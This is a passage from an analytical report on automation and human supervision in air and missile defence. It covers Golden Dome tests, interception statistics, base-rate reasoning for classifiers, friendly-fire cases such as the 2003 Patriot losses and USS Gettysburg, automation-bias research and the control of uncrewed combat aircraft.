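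The programme's first two large tests, one of them held in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, checked its command software and the links from sensors to weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, said the team designed them to strain the test sites and to be "the biggest that we've ever done". In November his colleague Marcia Holmes said the command system had "passed with flying colors" in multiple tests, but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) adds that details have been hard to obtain. The published accounts don't include the number of simulated missiles, the error rate or how much of the firing people approved. They are evidence that the parts can exchange data, but they don't show whether the system would choose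 well under attack.

The Pentagon's request for software that fuses threat data within five seconds, and preferably two, addresses the same problem, although Peck's account does not link it to Golden Dome. The software would attach a confidence score to each alert. The request leaves the degree of human control open, since the software would have to work with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop or in an automated process. Five seconds is negligible in a half-hour flight, but it would be a seventh of the 35 seconds in the orbital interceptor example and nearly half of the ship's 11 seconds.

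Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome but object that Guetlein described a slider "without deciding who moves it". Someone must judge whether the threat has accelerated, and decide which shots the system may then take by itself and which it must refuse. Software may also have to handle a track that could be a launch or debris. An enemy might also learn what moves the slider. For instance, if automation rose whenever 50 or more objects appeared, an enemy could launch 50 cheap decoys to make the system fire without human checks, or 49 real missiles to keep it waiting for approval.

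Gopalaswamy and Dant propose writing the rules beforehand and rehearsing them. Israel's Home Front Command, which warns the public of attacks, already works this way. A radar detection can set off an alarm within seconds with no human involvement, because officials fixed the rules in advance and practised them against thousands of real launches. They also point out that nuclear commanders have faced these questions of authority for 70 years and settled them through doctrine and law instead of software.

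The reply deals with the shortage of time, since people can debate a rule for months. But the Israeli example is easier than Golden Dome. A false alarm sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a false interception could use up scarce weapons or destroy another country's space rocket. Israel has also had thousands of real attacks to learn from, whereas nobody has faced a large intercontinental missile attack. Golden Dome's rules would have to rely on simulated attacks, so they could be wrong in the same way as an AI pilot trained against an inaccurate model of an enemy missile.

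The outcome may depend first on money. In April, Guetlein (2026) told the Senate in *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* that the programme would cost about $185 billion in total through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems, because the budget office priced everything in Trump's order and the Pentagon refused to brief it on the actual design. In August, Guetlein warned that uncertain funding for 2027 was already putting the programme at risk. In November, Holmes said the programme was still making progress with money Congress had already provided.

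### What the combat figures show

Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel during their 12-day war in June 2025, according to Israeli military figures reported by TWZ. JINSA (2025), a Washington institute that favours close military ties with Israel, counted 574 missiles. TWZ also cites a newspaper report that American and Israeli forces intercepted about 90%, but it is unclear whether that figure covers both missiles and drones.

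An interception rate also depends on which missiles are counted. Suppose an enemy fires 100 missiles and the defenders ignore 30 that are heading for open ground. If they destroy 63 of the other 70, they have stopped 90% of the missiles they tried to stop but only 63% of those fired. Both percentages are correct, but officials have an incentive to quote the higher one because it makes the defence look more effective.

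JINSA also found that Iran's hit rate rose by one to four percent in periods when more than 60% of the interceptors came from THAAD, an American system that stops ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot does. THAAD may not have caused the rise, since the defenders might have relied on it most when attacks were harder to stop or when Israel's own interceptors were running short.

A larger war between Iran and a coalition of the United States and Israel began in early 2026. Park, in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, reports that some Gulf states claimed to have intercepted 80 to 90% of Iranian missiles and drones. Nobody had independently verified these figures, and some of the interceptions may have been American. By May, according to TWZ, the US commander in the region credited the coalition with shooting down more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles.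 These counts don't give a success rate without the number of missiles and drones that got through.

Fast decisions were only one possible reason for the high rates. JINSA credited early warning, shared radar coverage and the forces the United States had moved into the region beforehand. American and Israeli aircraft were also destroying launchers on the ground. Park cites an Israeli estimate that 70% of Iran's ballistic missile launchers were out of action by the sixteenth day, which left fewer missiles for the defenders to face at once.

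The defence used interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. Cronkite News (2026) cites an estimate that US forces fired 402 Patriot interceptors in the first 16 days, at about $3.9 million each. TWZ reports these estimates of American stocks from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute:

| | Before the war | Ceasefire, 8 April 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
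|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptors | about 2,300 | 1,030 | 759–827 |
| THAAD interceptors | 452 | 232–262 | 234–278 |

The Patriot figures imply a fall of 64 to 67%, consistent with the Associated Press's separate estimate of at least 65%. The Pentagon disputes this and says it still has a deep arsenal. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the true stocks are secret and the estimates can span a wide range. For example, Small Wars Journal (2026) estimates that 190 to 370 of about 1,160 SM-6 naval interceptors were used in the war.

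The Associated Press reports that Lockheed Martin delivered just over 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025 and aims for a capacity of 2,000 a year by the end of 2030. *The American Military's Center of Gravity*, from the spending watchdog POGO, estimates that replacing the munitions fired in the war will take four to seven years. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, warns that low stocks may force commanders to take more risks with interceptions. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, as in the example above, firing one at each missile instead of two would raise the share of missiles that get through from 9% to 30%.

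With its stock of interceptors nearly gone, Ukraine has shot down few of the ballistic missiles fired at it. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026), Ukrainian forces shot down 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles (hypersonic means faster than five times the speed of sound) from September to November. The Ukrainian air force hasn't published the total number fired, but an outside research group estimated 331 over 83 days, a rate of about 8%. Even if that estimate were a third too high, the rate would be only about 10%.

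The cause seems to be supply. President Zelenskyy said in October that Ukraine was receiving 12 Patriot interceptors a month and needed 150 (The New Voice of Ukraine, *U.S. supplied Ukraine with just 12 Patriot interceptor missiles per month*, 2026). On the outside estimate, Russia was firing about 120 of these missiles a month, so 12 interceptors could have stopped at most a tenth of them. Raufoglu, in *Ukraine Critically Short Of Air Defenses*, describes an earlier large overnight attack in which Ukraine stopped no missiles.

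Interceptor stocks don't fully explain the gap between interception rates of 8% in Ukraine and 80 to 90% in the Gulf. The Gulf figures include drones, which are easier to shoot down, and Russian missiles may be harder targets than Iran's. Still, Park notes that Ukraine's rates were similar to the Gulf's when it had enough interceptors. A better AI could have helped Ukrainian crews choose which missiles to fire their few interceptors at, but it couldn't have raised the rate far above 10%.

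### Decoys and cost

Decoys are hard to tell from warheads in space because there is no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one. A balloon released beside a warhead follows the same path, and watching for ten more minutes doesn't help tell them apart, so the difficulty has little to do with reaction time. Air resistance separates them when they fall back into the atmosphere, but by then a minute or less remains. Guetlein told the Senate that adversaries are adding decoys and other devices for getting past defences, and are pursuing missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target.

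Suppose an attack contains 10 warheads and 90 decoys, and the defenders' software labels 90% of the warheads and 30% of the decoys as warheads. That gives 9 warheads and 27 decoys to shoot at. At two interceptors each, the defenders fire 72, and the remaining warhead gets through because they don't fire at it. Software that produced the same labels in a tenth of the time would not change any of these numbers. If it mislabelled only 10% of the decoys, the defenders would need 36 interceptors instead of 72.

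Machine learning could therefore be more useful for its accuracy than for its speed. But training examples are hard to get, because an enemy has good reason to hide its decoys until it uses them. A classifier trained on American guesses about those decoys could quickly produce wrong answers with high confidence.

Some failures have nothing to do with the computer's speed or accuracy. Gopalaswamy and Dant recall that in December 2023 drones flew over Langley, an air base in Virginia, on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them and there was ample time to decide what to do, but nobody could establish what the drones were for, and nobody had the authority to act.

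A side that wins every engagement can still be defeated by the cost of its interceptors. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that warships in the Red Sea stopped hundreds of drones launched by Yemen's Houthi movement with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as the drones. This comparison slightly understates the value of an interceptor, which also protects whatever the drone would have hit, and a warship costs far more than either. But an enemy that can afford a hundred drones for each interceptor can keep attacking until the interceptors run out. Guetlein called this kind of exchange "economically untenable" in the long term.

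Commanders reduce the cost mainly by using different weapons. Park reports that the Gulf states generally kept their Patriots for missiles and used helicopters, aircraft and short-range defences against drones. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the US Army's missile defences, said after the Iran war that "interceptors alone won't do it" and called for electronic warfare and directed energy as well. He also asked for better data sharing so that crews could decide faster.

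Lasers cost little per shot, but each can attack only one target at a time and has to stay on it for several seconds. If a laser needs five seconds for each drone and another second to turn to the next, it can destroy ten a minute. Good software would target the most dangerous drones first, but stopping an eleventh that arrived in the same minute would still require another weapon.

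## Mistaken targets: errors by people, by automated systems and by the two together

Most of what an air-defence radar tracks in a war is harmless to its operators, including returning fighters, tankers, airliners and sometimes birds. Even very accurate software will mistake some of these for enemies because it has to classify so many of them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system tracks 1,000 objects in a day, 990 of them friendly and 10 hostile. Its classifier flags 99% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the friendly ones. On average it flags 9.9 enemies and 9.9 friends, so a flag from this "99% accurate" classifier is right only half the time. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

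odds after a flag = odds before × (share of enemies flagged / share of friends flagged)

= (10 / 990) × (0.99 / 0.01) = 1

Odds of one to one mean that a flagged track has a 50% chance of being hostile. If engineers cut the share of friendly tracks wrongly flagged as hostile from 1% to 0.1%, about 91% of flags would be right. Catching 99.9% of enemies instead of 99% would barely change the share of flags that are right. The mix of traffic matters as much as the software. In a mass attack with 500 hostile tracks and 500 friendly ones, the original classifier's flags would be right 99% of the time. A crew that learned to trust it during such an attack could be badly misled the next night if most tracks were friendly.

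The same arithmetic applies to people. A sailor who knows the flight schedule can estimate better than the software how many friendly aircraft are in the air. But a mistake about the schedule can do as much damage as a faulty sensor.

Whether a 50% chance is enough to justify firing depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill 30 sailors on average, while a mistaken shot would kill the two people in a fighter. Firing then leads to fewer deaths on average whenever the chance of an enemy is above 2 / (2 + 30), or about 6%. If a mistaken shot would instead kill 290 people in an airliner, the threshold rises to 290 / (290 + 30), or about 91%. Law and policy involve more than this calculation, but it helps to explain why a crew under attack may fire at a track it hasn't firmly identified.

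### The Patriot losses of 2003

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado mentioned earlier as it returned to its base in Kuwait. On 2 April another Patriot interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. Such a missile would have been heading for the battery's radar, so the rules let the battery crew fire in self-defence. The British military inquiry found that they challenged the aircraft by IFF and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had failed without the aircrew knowing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers lacked the wider air picture that might have shown a friendly jet returning.

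The inquiry also criticised the classification rules, which engineers had based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, a much broader range than Iraq was likely to fire. As in the earlier example, the software was searching for a very rare kind of enemy among many friends. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track once the Tornado's flight path changed. But a crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar has only seconds to act and a strong reason not to wait.

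Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard contributed to the second loss. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Because they were, the first launcher to become ready fired.

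There was no ballistic missile. When the interceptor neared the target's expected position, it switched on its own radar and found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to stop the engagement after launch, a recommendation Hawley attributes to hindsight bias.

It is hard to say who or what made the mistake in either case. The computer misclassified the Tornado, but people wrote the rules and launched the interceptor. In the second case, radar interference created a false target, and software fired at it after a person gave an order meant as a precaution. This human step did not help because the person misunderstood what the order would do.

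By Hawley's count, two of the 11 Patriot engagements in the war, or 18%, were attacks on friendly aircraft. That is a terrible proportion, but with so few engagements, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. This rate indicates how far to trust a Patriot that has fired. The danger of flying near one also depends on the number of flights. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, so the same two errors amount to about one aircraft shot down for every 20,000 flights.

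After the second loss, the US Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, and in his view the decision left Patriot unable to do its job. The restriction did no harm because Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, but against an enemy with more missiles it could have led to many more deaths than the two mistakes had.

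### Hawley's diagnosis

After the 2003 losses, the US Army asked John Hawley to find out what had gone wrong. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, described the problem to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and wanted to know how to make soldiers vigilant at the right moment.

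Hawley doubts that anyone can reliably supervise a complex automated system, and thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect it. A supervisor has to stay alert through long periods when the system needs no help, and understand the surrounding airspace well enough to know when the system is wrong. Hawley thinks people are very poor at both.

Hawley also blames unwarranted trust. Patriot took its automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system built to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war. Few friendly aircraft fly there, while Patriot works in crowded lower airspace where a misclassified track is much more likely. Hawley calls the software "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous situations badly. Early Army guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode, but the Army grew confident in Patriot after it engaged Iraqi missiles in 1991, despite anecdotal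 reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during that war.

The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley concludes that a highly automated system becomes fully automatic in practice when its operators don't know enough to question it. The rules called for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined, and he says officials accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting the requirement.

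Hawley had described these dangers in a 1992 working paper, and he says a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him it had predicted what happened in 2003, though this is his own account. Two incidents can't show how much each factor contributed, but trust and training seem to explain them better than poor vigilance does. An inattentive crew would tend to react late or not at all, but these soldiers acted promptly on wrong information.

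The Army later added more oversight of decisions to fire and began teaching crews how to question the system's classifications, using cases like those of 2003. Hawley welcomes these changes but reports that training did not get much longer.

### When the crew had better information than it used

On 3 July 1988, fifteen years before the Patriot losses, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* misread correct data from the ship's Aegis system and shot down an airliner. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter on an attack run and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

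The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the ship's data tapes. They showed an aircraft climbing normally and transmitting a civilian code. Sailors in the ship's control room had reported that it was descending and speeding up, and one had linked it to a military identification (IFF) signal that probably came from a different aircraft, which was on the ground. Fogarty attributed the errors to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people expecting an attack unconsciously fit the evidence to that expectation.

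The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, compared with 11 seconds in the earlier example of a ship facing a fast missile, so lack of time doesn't fully explain the mistake. The equipment was also partly at fault. The large display did not show altitude, so a sailor had to read successive numbers off a small screen and work out whether the aircraft was climbing. A simple program could have made that comparison without error, but someone would still have had to believe the result.

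A similar mistake occurred in the Red Sea despite more modern equipment. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, hours after the carrier *Harry S. Truman* launched strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook two returning F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile destroyed it, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

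People aboard the cruiser *Gettysburg* believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Anyone who believes that will take an unknown track for an enemy, however carefully they reason. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and its crew had not helped plan the strikes. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), members of the watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return.

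Equipment failures then made the false belief seem justified. The ship's IFF was malfunctioning, but the sailors on watch did not know. If friendly aircraft answer a challenge 98% of the time and enemies never do, silence multiplies the odds of an enemy by 50. If the ship's own IFF is broken, no aircraft can answer, so silence is not evidence of an enemy. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been down for about three hours that evening. The Aviationist adds that the watch was changing over, that a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, and that the radar aircraft overhead also had a fault.

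At about the time of the shots, someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, one of the officers supervising the defence, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Supervision of this kind could not have saved the first jet and was too slow to protect the second, which survived because the missile ran out of thrust.

The investigation held the cruiser's captain responsible for the decision to fire, which it called "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose, but it also found that action at several levels could have prevented it. A summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only training, teamwork and a lack of "forceful backup" from the captain's subordinates. But a senior officer told reporters that the IFF software problem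 affected other ships as well, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, TWZ reports. So a person made the last mistake aboard *Gettysburg*, but earlier failures, including the software problem, contributed to it.

The investigators concluded that the captain should not have fired, given the "totality of information available" to the captain. If they were right, software that combined all of that information might have advised against firing, provided it could also tell that the ship's IFF was broken.

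### Two losses in 2026 with no established cause

Three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran. All six people aboard ejected safely. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

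A Kuwaiti fighter may have shot down the F-15s, although the phrase "air defences" suggests missiles fired from the ground, as in the Patriot cases. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites unnamed sources who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter and said ground fire was no longer the leading theory. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three jets. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) calls that claim uncorroborated. It also reports that Iranian pilots told state television in June that their low-level raid on a US base had caused the confusion, though they had an obvious reason to take credit.

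If, as reported, a single Kuwaiti fighter shot down all three F-15Es, its pilot made the same misidentification three times in one encounter. This would be a human counterpart to the earlier argument that identical copies of an AI may all fail together, because a pilot's mistake about a formation applies to every aircraft in it. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, and that a pilot who gets no friendly IFF reply should then identify the aircraft by eye. It is not clear whether the F-15Es' IFF was switched on, or what a ground controller may have told the Kuwaiti pilot. As late as October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses and gave no cause.

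Even less is known about the F-16 that went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December. Central Command's preliminary assessment is that the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iranian drone and missile threats to shipping and American forces. It is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The pilot is in good condition and a full investigation is under way.

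"Incorrect targeting" is the Pentagon's new term for friendly fire, though it sounds like a technical finding, perhaps about a sensor or a computer. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that the department's spokesman announced on 6 December that it would use the phrase whenever American or allied forces are fired on by their own side. An unnamed official confirmed that American forces had fired on the F-16. Central Command has not announced whether the other aircraft had a crew, or who or what identified the target, so the loss is not yet evidence for either side of the argument over whether machines would do better than people.

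### Tower 22: an enemy nobody recognised

Any comparison of these errors also has to count the attacks that get through, because a defence could avoid hitting friendly forces by never firing. On 28 January 2024 a drone struck Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. About 90 minutes earlier, the base had received an intelligence report that militias were openly discussing attacks on US forces, and the second-in-command had told the watch team to "stay vigilant". The base's radar then picked up an unknown object approaching, four minutes before the drone hit the troops' living quarters. According to an account of the Army's investigation in the Iran Times, no one assessed the object as a threat or ordered the sleeping troops to take cover.

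The base fired no interceptor because it appears to have had none, not because a person hesitated. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that four months before the attack, the Army's regional command turned down a request for a system able to shoot down drones, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. The command also refused a radar better suited to detecting drones. Ammon News' *Report reveals failures behind attack on U.S. base in Jordan* says the base had only electronic equipment for disabling drones or pushing them off course. An early press report that the base had Coyote interceptors appears to have been wrong, and The Intercept (2024) noted that the Army had not confirmed it.

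Faster software with authority to fire would therefore have had no weapon to fire. A machine with authority to sound an alarm, like the Israeli warning system described earlier, might have saved lives, since four minutes is long enough for many people to reach a shelter. But the base rate is again a problem. If nearly every unknown object near a base is a bird or a friendly drone, an alarm for each one would wake the soldiers so often that they might start ignoring them.

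### Experiments on vigilance and automation bias

Telling people to stay vigilant doesn't work for long. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a watch. In experiments he published in 1948, servicemen spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the normal distance, which happened 12 times every half hour. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28% in each of the other three.

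Mackworth's subjects watched a blank dial, which is duller than a Patriot display, and no missile was coming, so his test may overstate how much attention declines on a real shift. But the jumps they watched for were far more frequent than real attacks, and people generally find rare signals harder to detect. If detection drops by ten percentage points within the first hour, a supervisor on a quiet eight-hour shift is unlikely to be fresh for the one minute when a decision is needed.

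Later experiments tested automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. The pilots missed about 55% of the failures that the system did not announce. Those who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed that it was healthy. In interviews, many of them recalled other signs of fire that had never appeared. Sailors on the *Vincennes* similarly reported a descent that was not in the data in 1988, although they expected an attack because of the battle and not because of a computer's warning.

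The pilots had no comparison group working without automation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) included one, using 80 students in a simpler flight task. Everyone had the same reliable gauges, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

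People can become worse at catching a machine's errors when it nearly always works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked students to fly a simulated aircraft by hand, manage its fuel and watch an automated engine monitor. The students noticed about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Making a classifier more dependable may therefore make its supervisor less likely to catch the errors that remain.

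*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) used a task closer to air defence. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then kept or changed their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This mildly supports Hawley's emphasis on training, but the researchers measured the knowledge people already had and did not train anyone, and mistakes in an online survey put nobody in danger.

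None of these experiments used missile crews. Serving crews have more practice than students and far stronger reasons to check a recommendation, but they also face fear, noise and time pressure. The airline pilots' results suggest that professional experience alone is not enough protection.

### Whether a supervisor removes errors or adds them

In the example at the start of this section, the classifier flags 9.9 enemies and 9.9 friends. A supervisor may veto some of the flags on friends, but will also veto some of those on enemies, here assumed to be 5% of those flags. A crew that can choose its own targets may also fire at friends the classifier had cleared.

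| | Friends attacked | Enemies attacked, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Supervisor who vetoes 35% of wrong flags | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| Supervisor who vetoes 90% of wrong flags | 1.0 | 9.4 |
| The same supervisor, who also attacks 1% of the friends the classifier cleared | 10.8 | 9.4 |

The 35% in the second row comes from Skitka's experiment, in which students followed 65% of the wrong recommendations. The other rates are invented. In the last row, an excellent checker attacks more friends than the classifier would have alone, because a small error rate among 980 cleared tracks produces nearly ten wrong shots. A person who can only stop the machine may let a missile through with a mistaken veto, but only a person who can also start an attack can directly add attacks on friends.

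A 90% veto rate probably requires information that the machine lacks. Someone who looks at the same track on the same screen has no independent evidence that it is wrong, and neither Patriot crew had any. A call to the squadron, a flight schedule or a camera picture would help if there is time to use it. *Gettysburg*'s crew needed such a check but were instead misled by false beliefs about the returning aircraft. The evidence therefore supports human supervision where the supervisor has separate information and minutes to consider it. In the last seconds before a missile arrives, a supervisor is more likely to approve the machine's error than to correct it.

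These disasters cannot show which arrangement is safer overall. Investigators report at length on friendly aircraft that a crew shot down, but a log entry may be the only record of an operator rightly stopping a shot. The incidents also happened in different wars, with different numbers of friendly aircraft in the air.

To compare errors by people, software and the two together fairly, armed forces would have to collect data that is now missing. For every track a system classified, they would record what it recommended, what the operator knew at the time, whether the operator agreed, and what the object turned out to be. They could then replay the recorded sensor data to three groups: software alone, crews without the software's recommendation, and crews with it. The recordings should include broken IFF and missing datalinks, and the crews should not know when a hostile track is coming. Some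 sessions should last as long as a real watch, because a crew that expects an attack every ten minutes will be more alert than one at the end of a quiet night.

Comparing rates of rare errors requires many test tracks. If one arrangement attacks two in every 10,000 friendly aircraft and another attacks one, testers would need to run each arrangement on about 235,000 friendly tracks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Software can process that many recorded tracks quickly, but crews working in real time cannot. Testers could give the crews mostly difficult tracks, then use records of ordinary traffic to work out how often such tracks occur in service.

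## What people can still contribute before, during and after a fight

The US Air Force wants at least 500 collaborative combat aircraft by 2032, but it is still unclear how many one pilot will command at once. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports proposals ranging from three to eight. The number depends on what the pilot has to decide and how quickly. The mistaken shots at friendly aircraft suggest that a supervisor with only a few seconds and no independent source of information adds little to a machine's judgement. Many decisions in air combat, however, allow more time.

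### Before a fight

Before a fight, people can decide the aim of a mission, the limits on its weapons, the places nobody may attack and the conditions for handing more of the work to software, and they may have days to do it. In an invented example, a commander sending four uncrewed jets to guard a tanker orders them to stay west of a river until 14:00, fire no more than six missiles between them, and attack only aircraft that a pilot has approved. A lawyer can read such an order beforehand, and a second team can use a simulator to look for ways to defeat it.

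Software can apply some of these limits much more reliably than others. It can count missiles and read a clock, but keeping the jet west of the river is harder if the enemy jams satellite navigation. The aircraft then has to estimate its position from motion sensors, whose errors build up. If the error grows by 2 kilometres an hour, after half an hour the jet could be a kilometre past the river while its computer places it on the west bank. The commander would therefore have to set the boundary at least a kilometre west of the river. The limit-keeping software that Kohler describes on the X-62A would have the same problem, because it relies on the aircraft's estimate of its position.

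People have to decide what a mission is for, because no sensor can measure that. In the earlier example of matching interceptors to missiles, people had to supply the value of each target. Better AI could forecast how many homes would lose electricity if a missile hit a power station. The forecast might change the commander's mind, but someone would still have to set the values.

People also need to set the conditions for using more automation before a fight, which Golden Dome's planners have not yet done. A usable rule would name the officer who can switch a system to automatic, the evidence that officer needs and when that permission ends. The end time is easy to neglect. The Patriot computers involved in the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 had stayed in automatic mode after commanders put the launchers on standby.

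### During a fight

In the earlier example of two fighters 80 kilometres apart, the pilots have 133 seconds before they meet. A commander could spend ten seconds deciding whether to fight and use less than a tenth of that time, but would be late with nearly every turn if they tried to steer four jets by hand. A person in command is therefore most useful making a few large decisions, such as whether to engage, which aircraft should do what, and when to stop.

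The decision whether to engage depends more than any other on political knowledge and recent orders, so the case for having a person make it is strongest. Reassigning aircraft is easier to automate. Selmonaj and colleagues trained simulated agents that switch between attacking, defending and manoeuvring for position on the orders of a learned "commander" policy instead of a person. A pilot may know that a tanker matters more than the jets guarding it, but can include that in the orders before take-off.

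An order to call off an attack has to arrive before the weapon leaves the aircraft. If the aircraft is designed to attack unless it receives an order to stop, an enemy can block that order by jamming the link. If it is designed to hold fire until a person authorizes the attack, jamming can keep it from firing at all. Holding fire by default is safer for bystanders and friendly aircraft, while attacking by default is harder for the enemy to defeat. The Air Force's stated principle that its collaborative combat aircraft will not use weapons autonomously seems to require them to hold fire by default.

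### Commanding uncrewed jets from a cockpit

A pilot can give an uncrewed jet narrow or broad orders. A jet told to climb to 9,000 metres has to work out only its throttle and control-surface settings. A jet told to guard a tanker also has to work out its route, its spacing from other jets and where to point its sensors. Broad orders take less of the pilot's attention but make the aircraft harder to predict.

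In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A drone in flight for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* describes the test as simulated combat. F-22 pilots will be the US Air Force's first airborne controllers of these drones, according to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026). *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026) describes an earlier demonstration at Edwards Air Force Base, in which a team linked an F-35 to an MQ-20 drone with a tablet computer and a beyond-line-of-sight data link.

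The aircraft can also coordinate with each other. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several of them in formation and carried out long-range tactics against aircraft. The Air Force planned a harder test in Exercise Emerald Flag, where the jets would work with crewed aircraft in a large exercise for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*).

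These steps are useful, but getting one order to one jet is much easier than managing several in a fight. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, of the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on 1 December that operators already face "a massive cognitive load", and that connecting everything risks "drowning people in the data". Cropsey wants controls that are as simple to use as a phone, however complex the electronics inside. So far designers have concentrated on touchscreen tablets in the cockpit. Cropsey gave no measurements, but an officer whose office buys the aircraft has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

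### How many aircraft one person can manage

Researchers estimate the number from two times. Let *o* be the time a person needs to give an aircraft an order and check that it is following it, and *a* the time the aircraft can then work unattended. Each aircraft takes up this share of the person's time:

*o* / (*o* + *a*)

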